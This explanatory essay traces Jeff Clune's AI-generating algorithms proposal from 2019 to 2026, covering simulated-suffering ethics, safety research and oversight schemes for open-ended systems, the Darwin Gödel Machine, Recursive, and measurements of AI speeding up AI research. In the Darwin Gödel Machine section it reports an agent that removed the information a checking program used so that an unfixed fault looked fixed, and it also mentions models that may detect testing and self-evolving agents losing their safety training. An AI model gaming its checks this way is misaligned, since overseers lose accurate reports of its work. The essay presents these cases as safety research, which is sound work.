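Clune's last concern is that sufficiently complex artificial agents could have feelings such as pain. He expects many readers to dismiss this as science fiction, and he writes that raising such ideas is risky for his career. Nobody knows how matter produces feelings, but he sees no good reason to think that such agents could not have them. He asks the reader to imagine a computer simulating a human brain and body down to every subatomic particle. He thinks it likely that the simulated person would feel what the real one feels.

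That concern applies to any route to AI, but AI-GAs raise a further one because they imitate evolution. Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and an algorithm modelled on it might do the same to simulated animals. Clune asks whether it would be ethical to run such an algorithm if the suffering were essential to producing general AI, or merely helpful. He also asks whether society should ban such algorithms so that researchers concentrate on AI-GAs without suffering, and how to weigh the benefits of general AI against the suffering of virtual agents. He doesn't answer these questions, but argues that they are worth discussing because even a small chance of a huge harm deserves attention, as a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid would.

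An outer loop makes the problem harder because it needs a great many lifetimes, most of them those of agents that fail. Any suffering would also happen during the search, so a welfare test on the finished AI would come too late. Researchers would need a way to recognise suffering in half-developed agents, and a negative reward is not enough evidence. For example, POET penalises a walker for falling, but that gives no reason to think the walker's small network feels pain. Clune also looks forward to running different AI-GAs to produce alien minds and cultures that people could study. If those minds can suffer, researchers would have to justify each additional run morally, even after general AI exists.

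### Why Clune published

Clune explains why he promotes a route that he considers more dangerous. He believes that technology does more good than harm, though he accepts that general AI could be an exception. He thinks society is better off knowing about the route and its risks so that it can prepare. If AI-GAs are the fastest path, he also finds it hard to imagine that people won't take it, because he struggles to think of a powerful technology that humanity did not invent soon after it became able to. Very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish. He discussed it with them at length, respected their views and found the decision difficult, but he preferred a public debate to leaving the knowledge with a few experts.

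Clune's paper both warns people about AI-GAs and recruits researchers to work on them. If the technology is inevitable, that is a good reason to warn people but a much weaker reason to recruit researchers. Clune tells machine-learning researchers that the field is exciting and uncrowded, that rivals are less likely to publish their ideas first, and that working in it is a way to "future-proof" their research. He would not have needed to mention these attractions if he only wanted society to prepare.

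Even if an AI-GA is inevitable, its arrival date may not be fixed. Clune wants more researchers because he thinks they would speed up progress, so he can't also claim that recruiting them won't affect when an AI-GA arrives. Earlier arrival leaves less time for the safety research he calls essential. A better argument for recruiting, which he doesn't make, is that small experiments now might reveal the dangers while computation is still scarce. If nobody explores the approach until computation is abundant, the first successful AI-GA could be much more powerful. But this argument supports small experiments designed to study safety, whereas Clune asks for a general expansion of the field.

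Clune's premise can also be challenged. In issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, suggested that proof that AI cannot be made safe would help people coordinate not to build it, because nobody wants an AI that works against them. Shah thought a cautious developer would gain little from racing, though he would worry more if some developers did not believe in the danger. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an appeal to governments to reach an international agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. None of this proves that restraint would hold, but Clune treats it as hardly worth considering.

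Clune also had options between full publication and secrecy. He could have shown safety researchers the proposal first, or published the warning without the recruitment. Ecoffet and colleagues later pointed to computer security, where researchers try to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly, and to biodefence, where they weigh secrecy against the public's need for safety information. Within AI, OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 was a precedent, and it started a wide debate about when to publish, according to issue 115 of the Alignment Newsletter. But Clune's paper probably revealed little that was dangerous, since it doesn't explain how to reward an environment generator.

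### Control against creativity

Clune's work with Ecoffet and Lehman was a first attempt at the safety research he had asked for. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the creativity of an open-ended algorithm conflicts with its designer's ability to control what it produces. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
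- The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary training, designers usually try to reward their objective directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. A designer might reward survival, hoping to get intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

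Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction. Humans evolved drives that stood in for these goals, such as hunger and sexual desire, which worked well in ancestral conditions but work less well now. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. Most safety researchers would treat this gap between what was rewarded and what humans pursue as a warning. Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit in it, because humans used reason to question their inherited drives and came to value justice, love and intellectual life. They suggest that nearly everything of moral worth came from escaping evolution's incentives, and that designers might want their agents to do something similar.

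This depends heavily on who is judging. Humans approve of what humans came to value, but if evolution had been a designer that wanted as many descendants as possible, it would regard birth control as a failure. An AI that outgrew its training might likewise approve of its new goals, which would not reassure people who did not share them. The human example therefore shows that an agent can outgrow its incentives, but not that it will move towards anything good. Ecoffet and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating evolution *as if* its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. They also acknowledge that a very capable agent could keep a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, while fully understanding that it was trivial.

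The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, though they could see tameness directly and the foxes weren't deliberately faking it. But people who brought cane toads to Australia to control a pest caused great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, split it into identical copies, and continue each with different random choices. The more similar the agents the copies produced, the more researchers could infer about the others from a safety test on one. In another experiment, researchers would train a controller that receives an exact statement of the desired result and chooses the incentives for the search. This would test whether a search can be steered at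 all, separately from the problem of stating what people want.

They also propose a benchmark in which a quality diversity algorithm must find excellent solutions in some niches without ever discovering good ones in a set of forbidden niches. A simpler version for novelty search would be to collect as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. Safety tests usually examine the final product, but these benchmarks would also count dangerous things found along the way, which matters for an algorithm that keeps everything interesting it finds. Researchers could study failures outside the simulator by moving POET's walkers into a world with slightly different physics.

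In issue 115 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah welcomed the work but expected safety research for open-ended search to look very similar to safety research for general AI trained by deep reinforcement learning. He saw "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved". He was most interested in how properties of an environment shape the agents trained in it, such as what makes them risk-averse, because the answer would help with both approaches.

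His view fits most of the problems that Ecoffet and colleagues list, since badly chosen rewards, unfamiliar conditions and opaque agents also occur in ordinary reinforcement learning. But a difference in difficulty can determine whether a method is usable. A reviewer who can examine one agent a month cannot supervise an algorithm that produces a thousand a day, even if the questions to check are the same for each agent.

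### Does open-endedness need its own safety research?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that it does. They start from a formal definition that Clune's paper lacked. Let A(t) be the output of a system at time t, such as an invention or a new skill, and let M(t) be an observer's model of the system after seeing its outputs up to then. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts an output, and E denotes the average. The system is open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that for any times t < t′ there is a still later time t* for which

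E[L(M(t), A(t′))] < E[L(M(t), A(t*))]

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet a later output that is harder to predict. Learnability means that for t < t′ < t*

E[L(M(t), A(t*))] > E[L(M(t′), A(t*))]

so an observer who has watched for longer predicts better. For common measures of loss, a higher loss means that the observer gave the output a lower probability. Sheth and colleagues conclude that an open-ended system is necessarily unpredictable, and that this undermines attempts to guarantee its safety.

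The mathematics does not fully support the conclusion about safety. The definition makes the exact output unpredictable, but a person may still be able to predict whether it will be harmful. A system that composed ever stranger melodies would qualify as open-ended, yet its listeners could be confident that no melody would contain instructions for making a virus. The danger depends on what the system can produce. Sheth and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend fixed rules and say a system can remain open-ended within them. Learnability also offers some hope, because an overseer who keeps watching the system will predict its output better than one who only approved it at the start.

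They add several risks to those in the earlier papers. A safety test can go out of date as a system's goals change. Agents that are harmless individually may push each other into situations where causing harm is the only way to keep up. Small early accidents can affect everything that follows, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause, and courts may struggle to hold a developer responsible for behaviour that nobody designed. New inventions might also arrive faster than society can absorb them.

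Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which a system can have at most two. Drug discovery would have to proceed slowly, while a video game could accept more risk for more variety. They give examples of this trade-off but don't prove it. It seems plausible while safety checks are slow and expensive, but better checks could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

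Many of the safety researchers' proposals concern oversight that adapts as the system changes. A monitor that uses little compute could inspect every output and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model or a person. A second open-ended system could search for harmful outputs in advance, so that developers could stop the main system if it came close to one. Developers could also limit how much each new output differs from earlier ones, or set a "complexity budget" that keeps outputs within human understanding.

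These ideas are more concrete than anything in Clune's safety section, but they don't solve the problem he raises. An overseer that is itself open-ended is unpredictable by the same definition, so it needs oversight too. A system that looks for harmful outputs may find some that nobody would otherwise have found. And a strict complexity budget conflicts with the purpose of an AI-GA, which is to produce minds at least as capable as the people checking them.

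Much of what is new since 2020 comes from language models. Sheth and colleagues point out that open-ended systems now often use them to judge what people would find interesting, and that such a system can follow written principles and explain its decisions in ordinary language. The agents Clune imagined, evolving in their own worlds, offered no such access. Written explanations can be incomplete or misleading, but they give an overseer something to check. The discussion no longer covers simulated suffering.

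The same five researchers took a harder line in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), the version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July. They say that these challenges "differ qualitatively" from those of static or task-bounded models. Shah made a different comparison, between open-ended search and general AI trained by deep reinforcement learning, which might also keep learning after its release. Both views can be right if the important difference is between systems that stop changing and systems that don't. Early evidence points that way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes agents that lose their safety training when they train on their own data, and tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that safety declined with some kinds of self-modification but not with another.

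## From the paper to self-improving AI, 2020 to 2026

### Reception

In December 2019, Clune argued for AI-GAs in a workshop talk at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the abstract of *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, he called the approach "an all-in bet on meta-learning" and sorted his Uber team's work by pillar. He put plastic networks and ANML under learning algorithms and POET under environments. The boundaries between the pillars were loose from the start. Clune listed Generative Teaching Networks, for example, under architectures even though they generate training data, presumably because they speed up architecture search.

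According to *Getting AI to create itself*, Heaven's 2021 feature for MIT Technology Review, he was at OpenAI weeks later, and the company liked the idea enough to hire most of his old Uber team as well. Heaven also described AutoML Zero, a Google system that gave an evolutionary search only basic mathematical operations. The search assembled a neural network and wrote gradient descent in what Esteban Real, who developed the system, called "the exact six lines". This was better evidence for the second pillar than tuning an existing learning rule, though Heaven noted that the system did little a human designer would not have done. Jane Wang of DeepMind, who had helped invent one of the main meta-learning methods, had reservations about control, because an open-ended system is valuable for producing what nobody expected. Heaven treated general AI as a fantasy for the time being.

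When Clune discussed the proposal on a podcast in December 2022, he still organised it around the three pillars. But the reading list in TWIML's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022) includes a project that the 2019 paper had not planned for, in which an agent learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing. Academic interest continued into 2026. That year, the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* framed its outlook with "Three Pillars of General Intelligence", a phrase close to Clune's, and ICLR, another leading conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement. One of the workshop's prizes went to a paper that Clune co-wrote on meta-learning the design of an agent's memory.

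### Which path produced language models?

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. These models became far more general than anything AI-GA researchers had built, so it matters which of Clune's paths produced them.

Their architecture came from the manual path. People invented the transformer, the standard design, which relies on attention, one of the building blocks on Clune's 2019 list. Automated searches have since found improvements, such as the linear-attention variants of Xu and colleagues, but the searches started from a working human design.

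The learning algorithm is partly designed by hand and partly learned. People chose gradient descent and the goal of predicting text, but a trained model can also learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given definitions of three invented words, for example, it can usually write a sentence that uses them. This resembles the RL² network, in which a slow outer process sets the weights and fast learning then happens in the activations. OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 this way in 2020, with prediction over the whole collection of training text as the outer loop and learning within one passage as the inner loop.

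If the comparison holds, ordinary training produced a learning algorithm without the kind of search that Steven Byrnes thought impractical. Each result in his outer loop takes weeks or months, whereas a language model's training provides a correction at every word, and each "lifetime" lasts only as long as one passage. That supports Clune's claim that learning can produce learners, but it doesn't show that an outer loop can design one that keeps learning for years. A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the text is gone, unless another part of the system stores it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that large models increasingly reproduce behaviours that researchers used to engineer with special training, but adds that it remains hard to say how far this is genuine meta-learning.

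Language models fit Clune's proposal least well in its third pillar, the generation of learning environments. They first train on human-written text that developers collect and filter. Later stages look a little more like what Clune proposed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. But people generally decide what kinds of problem to include, whereas an open-ended generator would have to decide that itself.

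People supplied the architecture, the outer learning algorithm and most of the training material, while the fast learning inside the model emerged from training. Because people chose most of the parts, this is mainly the manual path. It went better than Clune had feared, since developers did not have to discover dozens of separate modules and then join them.

### Building on human data

Clune responded by making these models part of the proposal. He gave a talk called *Open-ended and AI-generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* in 2023 and again at the University of Toronto in September 2025. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Clune (2025) wrote in the Toronto abstract that such models create new opportunities for algorithms whose agents "truly keep innovating and learning forever".

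In his slides for a related lecture, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune asks whether anyone can make an AI-GA "without a planet-sized computer" and answers yes, by starting from human data. In the Minecraft project, which shows how this can work, his team at OpenAI first trained a network to infer which keys a player had pressed from the video before and after each moment. This is easier than predicting what the player will do next. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and then trained a second network to predict the next action from recent frames alone. With further reinforcement learning, the second network learned to make diamond tools, which take a person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random would almost never earn the reward it needs to learn such a task.

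Clune also used human data to answer a question he had left open in 2019, which was what to reward an environment generator for. POET kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard. That isn't enough, because an agent can keep improving at something pointless, such as memorising ever more digits of pi, to use Clune's example. Hand-written measures of novelty also fail, because a robot rewarded for new movements may twitch forever. His group's system OMNI therefore gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which candidate tasks would be interesting next. It combines the answer with a measure of how fast the agent is learning each task. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained this way mastered more tasks than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

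This works around the problem of defining what is interesting by relying on human taste. However, a judge trained on human writing may reject odd-looking stepping stones that people would also have rejected, and Clune's original argument for open-ended search was that such steps matter. The approach also makes the computing problem much smaller. Clune says pretrained agents let researchers skip ahead in evolution's 3.5 billion years and "leapfrog to the interesting part".

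Three later systems apply the revised plan:

- **OMNI-EPIC** advances the third pillar. A language model writes the code for a new simulated environment and its reward, and a second check discards tasks that aren't interestingly new. Starting from simple tasks such as kicking a ball into a goal, it went on to produce one-against-one football, restaurant table service and a search-and-rescue exercise. Because code can in principle describe any environment, Clune regards this as Darwin Complete.
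- **Automated Design of Agentic Systems** belongs mostly to the first pillar, if "architecture" includes the program built around a language model. One model writes new agents in Python, tests them and stores the good or unusual ones as material for later designs. The agents it found beat hand-designed ones on reasoning problems, and some of the designs also worked in subjects they were not developed for.
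- **The AI Scientist** applies the method to machine-learning research, and so to the first two pillars. It proposes an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. A paper by its second version passed peer review at an ICLR workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference, and *Nature* published an account of the project in March 2026.

Clune also counts Genie under the third pillar. This DeepMind model, trained on unlabelled online video, turns a text description or a sketch into a playable world. According to his CV, the driverless-car company Waymo uses Genie's successor, Genie 3, as a training simulator.

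### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Clune and colleagues released in 2025, is the descendant of AI-GA that best fits the phrase "self-improving AI". Its name refers to an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody knows how to find such proofs for realistic software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

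The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, a language model with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants but giving every working agent some chance. A language model reads records of tasks the parent failed and suggests an improvement to the parent's program. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

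Keeping weak agents in the archive follows from quality diversity and POET. Suppose one agent gains a tool for viewing part of a file, and its score drops slightly because it uses the tool clumsily. A search that kept only the best agent would discard it. With the archive, a descendant could learn to use the tool well and overtake the other agents.

Clune's group developed the system with Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and compares them. Zhang and colleagues ran one version without the archive and another in which a fixed agent made all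 the modifications. Both did worse than the full system, which suggests that the archive and the self-modification each contributed.

Much of the system stayed fixed. The language model's weights never changed, so the agents got better at using the model, but the model didn't become more capable. People chose the benchmarks, and the agents couldn't change the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. The experiment also depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at improving itself. This is plausible because the agents are themselves code, but it would be much less plausible for an agent that gets better at chess.

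Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments and kept a record of every modification. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to reduce cases in which an agent claimed to have used a tool when it had not. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the information that the checking program relied on, without fixing the fault. The researchers could trace the change through the record, but only because they knew to look for it. Sakana AI says the failures it has seen in two years of building self-improving systems include shortcuts around constraints and changes that pass benchmarks but fail in use. It calls these the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

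### Recursive

Clune's CV lists him as a co-founder of Recursive from January 2026. The company, also called Recursive Superintelligence, came out of stealth in May with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, lead it. GV, an investor in the company, notes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that four of its employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune. His CV also lists him as a scientific advisor in 2025 and 2026 to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio set up to develop safer kinds of AI.

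Clune explained his own decision in an essay for the launch, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably, though they were not quite the same in 2019. An AI-GA could begin with an outer loop as unintelligent as natural selection, whereas Recursive begins with language models that can already write code and discuss experiments. The new method may well be quicker, but it no longer tests whether general intelligence can arise from simple ingredients.

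Clune gives three reasons for the work. First, he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. Second, he considers self-improving AI inevitable, as he did in 2019, so he wants people who care about safety to build it. His third reason is that open-ended search can be used to look for dangerous behaviour, which is more specific than anything in the original safety section. In Rainbow Teaming, for example, an algorithm collects many kinds of prompt that make a model misbehave, so that developers can correct the faults. This is useful, but finding many failures doesn't show how many remain, and a model that detects it is being tested may not show the most important ones.

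He writes that Recursive will prioritise safety and expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. The essay names no level of capability at which the company would stop and no outside body that would check its safety work. These omissions matter because his argument from inevitability justifies taking part only if Recursive is more cautious than its competitors.

The company published its first results on 11 June 2026. In Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), it describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. It set records on three benchmarks:

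| Benchmark | What the system had to improve | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Prediction error of a small language model after five minutes of training, in bits per byte of text (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 low-level programs for graphics processors, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

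The Speedrun gain is less than 3%, but people had already been lowering that record for two years. In NanoChat, Recursive competed with a community of several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. The community's best solution needed roughly 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to reach an earlier reference score. Recursive's solution combined many changes to both the architecture and the learning algorithm, including a richer short-term memory, different attention and a modified optimiser.

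People still played a large part. They built the research system, chose the three goals and selected benchmarks with clear scores, fast experiments and evaluators that they could protect against cheating. The search also began from code that people had optimised. When Recursive started the search from a plain transformer instead, it reached 0.9344, again ahead of the community's best. The company cautions that this doesn't prove independent discovery, because the underlying models' training data may have included many of the published techniques.

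In these runs, the system improved small models and processor code, but the results do not include a better version of the large models doing the research. In a conference talk, Socher (2026) made a similar distinction between truly self-improving research systems and short optimisation runs like those on NanoChat. The company has since made a $410 million agreement for computing from Amazon's cloud division, which gives it the means to try something bigger.

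### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Larger developers have pursued the same goal without the AI-GA label. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by the end of November 2026 Google DeepMind was attributing advances in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, and that AI agents controlled part of the computing resources for developing the next ones. This shows that AI does part of the work, but not how much it speeds the work up. If the remaining improvements are harder to find, AI might do a growing share of the work while progress continues at its old rate.

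The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they examined internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

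The effect is real, but its size is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores mostly concern well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the central judgement. The amount of code is an even poorer guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

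In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is less useful as a warning if Anthropic and METR can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

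AI is much worse at finding new ideas than at improving a known score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Salvaggio describes a similar study in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled much of the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

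Clune would recognise that failure, because an archive of varied solutions should keep a system from getting stuck on one line of improvement. Recursive's June benchmarks did not test whether an archive does this in open research, because each had a single score to improve. Clune told Der Spiegel (2026) that self-improving AI is about where image generation was ten years ago, and that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on the subject at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, told the magazine that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans. His first example was how an AI gets its goals.
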